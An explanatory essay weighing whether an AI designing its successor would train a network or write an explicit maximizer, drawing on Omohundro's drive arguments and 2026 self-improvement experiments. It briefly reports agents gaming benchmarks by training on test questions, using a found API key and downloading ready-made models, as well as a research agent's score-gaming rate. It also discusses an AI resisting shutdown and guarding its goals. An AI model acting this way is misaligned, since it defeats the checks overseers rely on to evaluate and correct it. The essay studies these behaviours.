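# Would an AI that designs its successor train a network or write an explicit maximizer?

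## What is the question, and what would each kind of successor be?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design machines better than itself and would therefore be the last invention people needed to make.

An AI told to build a better AI has two broad options. It can train a neural network, which means choosing a network, gathering data or tasks, and letting an automatic procedure adjust the network's numbers until it performs well. Or it can write a program in readable code that contains an explicit goal and works out which actions will achieve it. Either way, the result is a successor, meaning a more capable AI system that an existing AI designs or builds, including a changed version of itself.

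In 2007 and 2008 Steve Omohundro, who ran an AI company called Self-Aware Systems, argued that self-improving systems of every kind would end up as explicit maximizers, with their objectives written down. The leading AI systems since then have been trained networks. Nobody wrote down whatever goals they may have, and they have started to do parts of AI research. Whether Omohundro's forecast still applies to them matters in practice, because an inspector could read a written objective in the successor's program but would have to infer a trained successor's goals, mostly from behaviour.

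### A gradient step and an expected-utility search

Gradient-based training means adjusting a network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers a measured error or raises a reward. The weights are just numbers that the network multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* introduces the idea through linear regression, where a model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and every way of filling them in gives a different candidate model. Squared error decides which candidate is best. Deep learning puts a large neural network in place of the straight line, and it searches for good values by gradient descent. One step of that search is

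new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, so subtracting the gradient from the weights moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

To see how training adjusts a weight, suppose a model predicts *y* as *a* times *x*, where the weight *a* is currently 2. A training example has *x* = 3 and *y* = 9. The model predicts 6, which is off by 3, so the squared error is 9. The slope of that error with respect to *a* is −18, so a step size of 0.01 raises *a* by 0.18, to 2.18. The prediction rises to 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05. Real training repeats this process many times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

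The written goal is the loss, which belongs to the training program. The finished network does not contain the loss or use it. You could not tell from the number 2.18 that training had used squared error. The network has dispositions that lowered the loss on its training examples, and we have to test it to find out how they make it behave on other inputs.

An explicit maximizer keeps its goal somewhere else. It is a program that contains a written objective and, while running, searches for the action that scores highest on it in expectation. The objective takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the program can rank outcomes and compare gambles. The program also needs probabilities for what each action would lead to. It then computes, for every action it is considering,

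expected utility = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × utility)

and takes the action with the highest total. The philosopher Adam Bales gives a small case to build on: Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. A program whose utility function simply counts pounds would score the bet at 3 and refusal at 0, and would bet. Now change one line, so that losing £4 has a utility of −12. The bet scores −1 and the program refuses. Its beliefs about the coin have not moved at all. No comparable edit exists for a trained network. To make it more cautious about bets, a developer has to assemble examples or rewards and run more gradient steps, and those steps shift weights that the network also uses for other things.

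Training a network also requires written code, since a person or an AI has to write the program that lays out the network, loads the data and updates the weights. The choice is whether the successor's actions come from the written code itself or from the weights that the code adjusted. A practical explicit maximizer doesn't evaluate every possible future, but searches a small part of the tree of possibilities and estimates the rest. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each moment, looking ahead just ten moments would mean evaluating 100^10, or 10^20, branches.

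### What coherence means

A coherent agent acts as if it has one consistent set of preferences. The usual example of an incoherent agent is one whose preferences form a cycle, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes one that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If this agent starts with an apple, it will pay a trader one cent to swap it for a quince, because it likes quinces better. For the same reason, it will pay another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has its apple back, is three cents poorer, and is willing to make the same trades again.

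No utility function can describe an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples, because the number for apples would have to be higher than itself. Someone could keep charging the agent a small fee to swap each fruit for the one it prefers, which economists call a money pump.

Bales lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, and avoiding cycles is only one of them. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity rules out the fruit cycle. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third thing. Continuity requires, roughly, that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble that almost certainly yields A and otherwise yields C is better than B, and a gamble that almost certainly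 yields C and otherwise yields A is worse than B.

Bales shows that an agent can violate continuity without being vulnerable to a money pump, although popular versions of the argument assume that violating any of the four axioms makes an agent vulnerable. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This is strange, but it never guarantees the agent a loss. So a system could avoid every money pump and still not behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

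Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent would do in each situation and 0 to every other action, the agent is a perfect maximizer. By this test, a robot that only twitches is a maximizer, and so is the fruit trader if we assume it likes swapping fruit. "Coherent" therefore has content only once somebody specifies which outcomes count. In the fruit case, those outcomes are the fruit and money the agent ends up with, and by that standard it is losing.

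For systems that answer in words, incoherence also includes preferences that change with the wording of the question or from run to run. A model might pick plan A when asked which of two plans to adopt, and pick plan A again when asked which to reject. Answers can also vary between runs because language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. This variation is harmless if the model is indifferent between the answers, but incoherent if the model has a firm preference in one run and the opposite preference in the next.

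### Omohundro's argument

The forecast that self-improving AI will turn into an explicit maximizer comes from Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, and he gave short versions of it in two talks. The forecast starts from a loose definition of an intelligent system. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines it as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world, whether its builders used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

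A powerful enough system of this kind will consider changing itself, because a better algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its existence. But self-modification also endangers its current goals. A change that subtly altered them would make all its later versions pursue something else, and those versions will modify themselves too. So the system has to get clear about what its goals are before it starts. Omohundro granted that the first builders might leave the goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm", but claimed that the system would work out what they were. The most important claim in the 2008 paper is that objectives left implicit in a complicated circuit or program are unlikely to survive later modifications. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes this claim in order to question it.

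Omohundro next argued from clear goals to a utility function. Realistic goals conflict. A chess robot that should also play checkers needs a way to weigh one game against the other, which numbers provide. He then used the economists' theorem that an agent must either behave as if it maximizes expected utility or be open to losing resources for nothing. His example of such a loss was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles.

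People and animals get by with plenty of such weaknesses. Omohundro argued that evolution removes only the ones a species encounters. In the earlier of the two talks, Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit. He argued that a self-improving AI would search its own design for every possible weakness before any caused trouble, and repair them all, provided the repairs did not take too many resources.

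The resulting agent has two parts, a utility function for its preferences and a probability distribution for its beliefs, and Omohundro stressed that the two "are represented separately". The agent then protects the utility function above everything else, for example by copying it and locking the copies away.

### Why the argument fits a trained network badly

The idea of a separate utility function fits a hand-coded program well. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* uses the newer name "wrapper mind" for an agent of this kind, whose whole capability is wrapped around an unchanging goal. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. In such a design, the planner and the utility function are separate modules, and any planner works with any utility function as long as their inputs and outputs match.

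A trained network does not store its preferences separately from its predictive model. A language model uses the same weights to predict what a piece of code will do and to decide which code to write. Nobody can identify a block of weights that holds only the preferences, so there is no small file to copy and protect. Omohundro considered that storing a utility function might take up a significant part of a system's resources, in which case the system might delete some of it, but he thought this unlikely to matter. For a network whose preferences are spread through all its weights, such large storage requirements seem to be normal.

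This alone does not refute him, because he said in advance that the goals might start out implicit. His prediction was about what the system would do next, and three problems stand in the way of that step.

Bales distinguishes an agent that computes with an internal utility function from one that merely behaves as if it did. The economists' theorem concerns behaviour, so it gives no reason to think that a well-behaved network would contain, or need, a written list of utilities. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh make a related point in *AI prediction case study 5*. They write that Omohundro's argument relies on a key assumption, that an AI would rewrite its goals as a utility function, which the theorem does not directly imply. The case for an explicit utility function therefore rests on the other part of Omohundro's argument, which is about keeping goals intact through self-modification.

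A commenter on *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* pointed out a gap in that strand too. An AI could produce a successor with suitable goals without ever stating those goals, just as one can produce a composite number without writing down its factors. Training is the obvious method. An AI that copies its own weights and trains the copy a little further has made a successor that probably resembles it, without needing a description of its own goals. How close the resemblance is, and whether it would satisfy the AI, are open questions.

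The remaining problem is one of access. AI Impacts lists conditions that have to hold before the threat of exploitation changes an agent, and among them are that the agent can detect its inconsistency and is in a position to alter its preferences. A program that stores its preferences as a table can check the table for cycles in moments. A network has no table. It could question itself across thousands of pairs of options and look for contradictions, which is laborious, and the results would hold only for the wordings it tried. It could then train the contradictions away, but that means more gradient steps, and the product is a somewhat more consistent network, still without a written objective. (Whether an incoherent agent would have any reason to go to this trouble is a separate matter.)

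Gradient-based training resembles evolution more than the far-sighted self-inspection Omohundro describes, because it corrects only the errors that show up on the training examples. If successors are made this way, his reason for expecting the last irrationalities to disappear does not apply.

### The argument under test

These doubts suggest a forecast opposite to Omohundro's. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

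1. AI research is done by training.
2. An AI that automates AI research will continue by training.
3. Training passes on the maker's incoherence or recreates it.
4. So successors will not be explicit maximizers.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Premise 1 is about present practice, so what engineers and AI research agents do to improve a model can confirm or refute it. It is nearly true, though the word "training" leaves out a good deal of hand-written code around the model.

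Premise 2 is a prediction, and a weaker one, because a habit of human researchers need not carry over to an AI that writes code much faster than they do. Whether it holds depends on what AI systems choose when they are free to decide how to solve a problem, and on how well AI-written programs perform compared with trained networks. If those programs matched trained networks across a widening range of tasks, an AI would have less and less reason to keep training networks.

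Experiments can test premise 3 fairly directly. Researchers can train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, and check whether the student shows the teacher's particular contradictions. Testing "recreates" requires checking whether networks trained without such a teacher are also inconsistent, and whether they become less so as they get more capable. A steady decline in inconsistency would count against the premise even if distillation copied every flaw.

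Mixed designs, in which someone codes the objective and trains everything else, are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the conclusion. If they work well, an AI might keep using training and still produce an explicit maximizer.

### Three distinctions that often get merged

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three distinctions as one. A system can be trained or written. It can have an explicit objective that it consults, or only an implicit one that an observer attributes to it based on its behaviour. And its behaviour can be coherent or incoherent. Omohundro's forecast groups "written", "explicit" and "coherent" together, and the argument above groups "trained", "implicit" and "incoherent" together, but the properties in each group don't go together by definition.

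The fruit trader needs only three lines of code, one for each swap it accepts. It is entirely hand-coded and anyone can read it, but it is incoherent. It also has no objective, because its code contains rules for what to do but no statement of their purpose.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is a parable about a machine whose behaviour various experts try to explain by giving it a goal involving the colour blue. It concludes that the mistake began with calling the robot a blue-minimizer. A rule such as "if the camera image is bluer than a threshold, fire" does not rank worlds by how much blue they contain. If the robot were fitted with glasses that turned everything yellow, nothing in the rule would make it take them off. Most software works this way. An AI could write a very capable successor as a huge collection of such rules, and that successor would be hand-coded without being a maximizer.

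Traditional chess programs come closer to being explicit maximizers. They hold a written measure of how good a position is and search for the move that leads to the best one. Omohundro opened his case with a chess robot that resists being switched off. A commenter on *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* objected that actual chess programs beat every human without resisting, and would not resist even with unlimited computing power. Others in the discussion explained that such a program represents only the board, so its search cannot produce a plan involving its own power supply. One of them added that a general AI with the goal of playing chess might well behave as Omohundro feared. An explicit maximizer's behavior thus depends heavily on its world model, which represents how the environment responds to actions, as well as on its written objective.

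Conversely, a trained network can be coherent. Suppose a network gives each option a single score, regardless of the alternatives, and a line of code picks the highest. The resulting choices among apples, pears and quinces cannot form a cycle, because the scores put the options in a single order, though the scores themselves may be foolish. Researchers could also reward a language model for giving the same answer under different wordings. To the extent that this worked, the network would become more coherent while its objective remained implicit. A network might even learn to carry out something like a search over outcomes within its weights. It would then act much as an explicit maximizer does, although no one would have written its objective and no one could simply read it from the weights.

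Shah offers a reason to care whether a utility function is explicit, even if behaviour is what matters. A utility function that somebody has represented has to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions are the ones likely to produce the single-minded pursuit of a goal that worries people. The artificial function that makes a twitching robot rational is far from simple, since it amounts to a list of everything the robot will ever do.

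Keeping the contrasts apart also exposes a flaw in the four-step argument. The conclusion is about how successors are built, so it doesn't depend on premise 3, which is about how they behave. If premises 1 and 2 hold, successors will be trained, and whether or not they are coherent, they will not be explicit maximizers unless someone adds a coded objective. Premise 3 supports a different claim, that successors will go on contradicting themselves, which could be false even if the conclusion is true.

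## What do AI systems do today when they build or improve an AI?

In most published experiments where AI systems build or improve an AI, they either train a neural network's weights, usually starting from a network that somebody else has already partly trained, or rewrite the scaffold, the ordinary program code that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Rewriting the scaffold looks more like a step towards a hand-coded successor, because it produces new code without changing the model's weights.

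A laboratory makes an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer a question. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. Pretraining a leading model costs far more than most outside researchers can spend, so the training experiments tend to give AI agents a finished base model and ask them to do the post-training.

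### Ten agents and one base model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, gave ten leading models the same base model and told each to turn it into the strongest model it could. The ten included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and several Chinese models. The base model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters (weights). NVIDIA had already made its own assistant, NVIDIA Instruct, from the same base model, so the results could be compared with a professional team's work.

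Each agent got 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs, $300 for calls to its underlying model, and up to six days. No human picked the training data or wrote the training code. The instructions didn't name a benchmark, so that the agents would have less reason to game one. The agents were told that their results would be judged by people and on unseen test questions.

The agents' recipes were much alike. All ten began with supervised fine-tuning, which takes prompts paired with good answers and applies gradient steps until the network gives those answers a higher probability. Six agents then added preference optimization. The commonest form of it, direct preference optimization, works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a model preferred one of the two. For each pair the training program computes

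loss = −log σ(β × (gain for the preferred answer − gain for the rejected answer))

An answer's gain is how much its log-probability has risen since this stage of training began. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the gains count. At the start, both gains are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training shifts the network towards the preferred answer until the quantity inside σ reaches 2, the loss falls to about 0.13. As before, the loss is part of the training program and not of the finished assistant, which contains no table of preferred answers.

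The agents spent much of their time getting training to run at all. NVIDIA had never trained the base model's end-of-turn marker, the symbol that ends an assistant's answer, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro cut its own message short by typing the marker into a command, then wrote itself a note not to do that again. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors, then gave up on the standard training library and wrote its own trainer, which ran about seven times faster. That trainer is readable code whose whole purpose is to adjust weights.

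To put 20 different benchmarks on one scale, Huang and colleagues measured how much of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA Instruct each new model had covered:

gap closed = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (Instruct's score − base score)

If the base model scored 20 on some test, NVIDIA Instruct 60 and an agent's model 50, the agent would have closed 75% of the gap. Each agent's headline figure is the median share of the gap closed over the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct was clearly ahead of the base model. Visitors to a conference and a website also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and their votes gave each model a rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between the two. The ratings below correct for length and formatting, because voters liked long answers with lists.

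| Agent | Last training step | GPU-hours used | Gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | preference optimization | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | preference optimization | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | preference optimization | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | preference optimization | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | fine-tuning | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | preference optimization | 666 | 35% | 982 |
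| Gemini 3.8 Flash | preference optimization | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | fine-tuning | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | fine-tuning | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | fine-tuning | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (made by people) | | | 100% | 1,094 |

Every agent produced a working assistant, and the best one matched NVIDIA's in the voting, but only after the results were corrected for style. On the raw votes, NVIDIA Instruct led by 1,182 to 1,161. NVIDIA Instruct was also tested with its reasoning mode off, which makes the agents' results look somewhat better.

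More computing power didn't produce a better model. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test that Gemini had written. People rated that model above two others that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

A second stage imitated what companies do after a release. Each agent got the votes on its own model's answers (between 213 and 276 comparisons), half the original budget, and three more days. Eight of the ten narrowed their gap to NVIDIA Instruct in the human ratings, with a median gain of 28 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model, which had been last, gained the most. It went from 207 points behind to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever", and changed its training answers and system prompt accordingly. But length can't explain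 all the gains, because Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points without writing longer answers. The gap on benchmarks hardly changed, moving by a median of 2 points. The agents also had extra time and computing power, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in human ratings came from the votes.

The instructions did not mention safety, but the models' safety changed anyway. After the first stage, three of the ten models gave more useful help with harmful requests than the base model did. In the second stage, MiniMax's model got much worse on the same test, going from 2.6 to 24.5 on a scale where lower is safer, while three others improved. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but the results are roughly what one would expect if the steps that make answers more popular also shift weights that the network uses for refusing.

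The agents did write some things that stayed in the finished product. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash submitted five versions of its model in which it had changed only the system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before every conversation) or the settings for choosing words. These small hand-written additions to a trained network don't give it a coded objective.

None of the ten resulting models was a successor in the full sense, since each was much smaller than the agent that trained it. GPT-6 Astra was no better at research on the last day than on the first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ran each agent only once and maintained the cluster themselves.

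### Four copies of Claude

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) got further with a smaller network in *Athanor*. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight graphics processors each and had them start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with about 4 billion parameters. The agents could read each other's notes and build on each other's models. They could not call a stronger model for help, and they were not told that a second set of tests existed.

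After 104 hours and about $12,000, the team of AI agents had raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3 on the six tasks it could see. The vendor's own assistant, trained from the same model family, scored 66.5. On hidden tests of the same abilities with different questions, the agents' model rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the vendor's. These margins are too small to show that the agents' model was better, and under the measurement settings the agents had worked with, the vendor's model was ahead by 0.3. But the agents had matched a company's post-training, and the hidden test results make it hard to attribute that to overfitting.

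The agents' winning recipe chained together four known methods: fine-tuning on public examples of step-by-step reasoning, reinforcement learning (which rewards the network for answers that a checker accepts), averaging the weights of several trained models, and rounds in which models learned from the team's own earlier ones. The agents contributed the order, the combination and small adjustments. For example, one agent changed how the network generates attempts during reinforcement learning. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the training of several agents.

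All four agents also settled on the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, and dropped them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this early agreement to the agents being copies of one model, which start with the same ideas about what works, and name the narrow range of ideas as the clearest limit on what the team could do.

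PostTrainBench, an earlier 2026 benchmark by Rank and colleagues, sets a narrower task. According to Huang and colleagues, an agent gets a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to train the model to do well on a single specified benchmark. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, using an API key they had found to generate training data with another model, or downloading a model that someone else had already turned into an assistant. The agents that downloaded a model instead of training one still relied on a trained network.

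### Nobody offered the agents another method

In all three cases, the researchers had chosen the method before the agents started. The results therefore show that AI systems can build their successors by training, not that they prefer to.

Huang and colleagues let agents choose the data and the training technique, but instructed them to train the strongest model possible from a given checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of the base model. To submit a model, an agent had to name the completed job that had trained it, and the rules forbade hard-coded outputs. Even if GPT-6 Astra had concluded that a written program with an explicit search would beat any network it could train, it could not have submitted that program. In Athanor, agents got starter code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and merging weights, which they could replace, but they too had to deliver a checkpoint.

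The training tasks for a research agent called Frontis-MA1 come closest to offering an open choice between training a model and writing explicit rules. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 tasks in which an agent writes a program that produces a file of predictions, and an automatic scorer compares the predictions with hidden answers. The score doesn't depend on how the predictions were made, so in principle a program of plain rules with no learned weights could compete. But the tasks come from machine learning competitions and datasets, and a quality filter is meant to remove any that trivial rules can solve. These choices are sensible if the aim is to teach machine learning, but they mean that the results provide little evidence about what an agent would do where rules were a serious option.

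None of these experiments tests whether an AI would choose training. A proper test would specify what the successor must do, accept any program that does it, count computing time and storage the same way for every approach, and check whether the submissions contain learned weights. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the agents learned about AI research from a literature in which nearly everybody trains networks. If four copies of Claude can settle on one dataset within an hour, they might settle on training just as fast, out of the same habit. To separate habit from judgement, an experimenter would need to include tasks where a written program is known to be better and see whether the agents notice.

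In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a machine learning technique that was new to them. They compared the results with a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments. So in autumn 2026 agents could combine existing training methods as well as a vendor's team but were weak at inventing new ones. Abandoning training altogether would presumably require even more invention, unless ordinary programming, which agents do very well, were enough.

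### What the laboratories report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

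The code in Anthropic's examples trains networks, serves them to customers or keeps the surrounding systems running. In one example, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure debugging setting in about two hours. In another, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. Even if the share of code that Claude writes rose from 80% to 100%, the next Claude would still consist of learned weights. The only difference would be that Claude had written all of the program that adjusts them.

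As a standard test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster, and Anthropic warns against reading it that way. But comparing models on the same code is sound, and the comparison shows that they are quickly getting better at speeding up training. This skill gives an AI that has to decide how to build a successor a reason to keep training networks.

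In a third case, Claude agents ran a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured progress against the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, but the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed all the experiments, which tested ways for a strong network to learn from a weak one's supervision.

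People still make most of the research decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from the end of November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while humans set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, and Huang and colleagues cite the company's figure that its models lead about a quarter of its AI research and development. The models' judgement is also improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases, up from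 51% for the best model five months earlier. This comparison favours the models because it uses only moments when the human had made a mistake. On 127 moments where the human's next move had been good, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

Whether any of this has made AI progress faster is in dispute, even inside companies. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 29, 2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its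 growing capabilities. The two statements may be about different things, since AI can do much of the work behind each release without speeding up overall progress. Where they conflict, the index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. The article describes the process as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance their successors, so Kavukcuoglu is crediting help with training.

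METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI development at Anthropic had accelerated, and found that it had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

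If AI speeds up its own development, companies may want a way to slow it down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories each adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw pretrained model compresses text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, weighs the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and both companies have now published their loss curves. Using pretraining loss assumes that the dangerous successor will come out of pretraining. A successor written as an explicit program would have no pretraining loss, so this kind of limit would not detect it.

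### Rewriting the code around a fixed model

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold selects the text the model gets, runs the programs the model writes, stores the results and determines what to try next. Scaffolds are ordinary code, so an agent that can program can improve them, including its own.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system that does this, called AIDE². At its centre is a research agent that receives some existing code and a way of scoring it, proposes one edit after another until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, and hands in the solution it thinks best. Some of its tasks ask for a trained model, some for a clever program that solves a combinatorial puzzle, and some for a better scaffold for another agent. Around this agent runs an outer loop, in which a second agent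 edits the first one's code:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent together with their grades, and rewrites the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent works through the whole set of tasks, with the same budget as every other version.
3. The system scores its solutions on private data that the research agent never sees, and averages the scores into a grade.
4. If the grade beats the best one so far, the rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits. Otherwise the old version stays.

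The fixed budget in step 2 keeps an agent from looking better just by using more resources, and the private data in step 3 make it harder to win by gaming the visible score.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in an eight-day run. Seven passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the system, had developed their own research agent over two years, and it scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The accepted changes included a new policy for choosing which solution to work on next and better ways to compress the agent's memory. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the first run was somewhat lucky. But the gains held up on four outside benchmarks that weren't used for selection, and the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. On a separate set of tasks, the agent's rate of cheating, meaning raising its visible score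 without really improving the solution, fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the loop had rewarded cheating less.

In this run, Claude Opus 4.7 improved a research agent by proposing rewrites of its code, with no gradient step in the improvement loop. Anyone could see what had changed by comparing the first version of the code with the last. But the new code still managed a trained network, Gemini 3 Flash, which powered every version of the agent. The code determined when to call Gemini, what to show it and which of its answers to keep. Neither model's weights changed during the run. Without Gemini, the best of the hundred versions could not draft or repair a program.

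AIDE² does contain a written objective, a formula that grades each agent, and one line of its outer loop picks the agent with the highest grade. In that respect it resembles an explicit maximizer more than anything the ten post-training agents produced. But it has no model of the future, so it has to run each candidate to find its grade. The objective also belongs to the procedure that selects the successor, while the selected research agent pursues whatever task somebody gives it next.

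The run was also not fully recursive. The research agent improved, but the engineers' outer agent did the rewriting throughout. Srikanth and colleagues later put one of the discovered agents in charge of the outer loop, and it too found rewrites that passed. However, the scores were so noisy, and repeat runs so expensive, that they could not tell whether it did the job better than the engineers' agent.

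An earlier system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. The 2025 system relies on tests instead of proof. A coding agent changes its own code, and the changed agent attempts a set of programming problems. Working versions go into an archive that later rounds can branch from, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to good ones. The language model inside the agent stays the same in this system too.

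A scaffold can also produce training data for the model it uses. *Frontis-MA1* describes a scaffold that searches for good machine learning programs by drafting, improving, debugging and combining them. The model that proposes the programs was then trained, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on the programs and revisions that performed well when run. Inside an identical scaffold, this training raised the average medal rate on a set of machine learning competitions from 39% to 61%. On a different benchmark, the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result rose from 50% to 70% when the trained model replaced its base model in the same scaffold, and from 20% to 50% when the new scaffold replaced another one around the same model. An AI that discovered a better way to search could therefore keep the method as code in the scaffold, train the next model on the results,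 or do both, which worked better in this system than either alone.

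## How far can AI-written programs already replace trained networks?

On many small games and control problems, AI-written programs now match or beat networks trained for the same task. They still tend to lose on tasks that need fine control of many joints, and one of their strongest advocates cannot imagine them recognising photographs. Most of the programs follow rules, but a few search for the action that scores highest and so count as explicit maximizers.

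These results bear on the second step of the four-step forecast, that an AI which automates AI research will continue by training.

Most of the networks that AI-written programs are compared with were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for what it does in a simulated environment. Training produces a policy, which is anything that turns observations into actions, so a short program can be a policy too. Researchers compare policies by their final scores and by the number of environment steps (single moves in the simulator) used to produce them.

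### Improving a program by editing it

Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs simulated games for AI research. Running a neural network in every test of the games took too much compute. According to *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), Weng instead asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write rule-based programs to play the games.

A plain request for a program that solves Breakout gave a mediocre result, so Weng asked Codex to run a whole cycle of experiments. Codex first tests the controls and works out how to read the state of the game. It writes a player, runs complete games, and saves the scores and videos. Then it looks for the cause of each failure, edits the code, simplifies it, and checks that the old scores still hold. Weng calls this process heuristic learning, and it improves the player without changing any weights.

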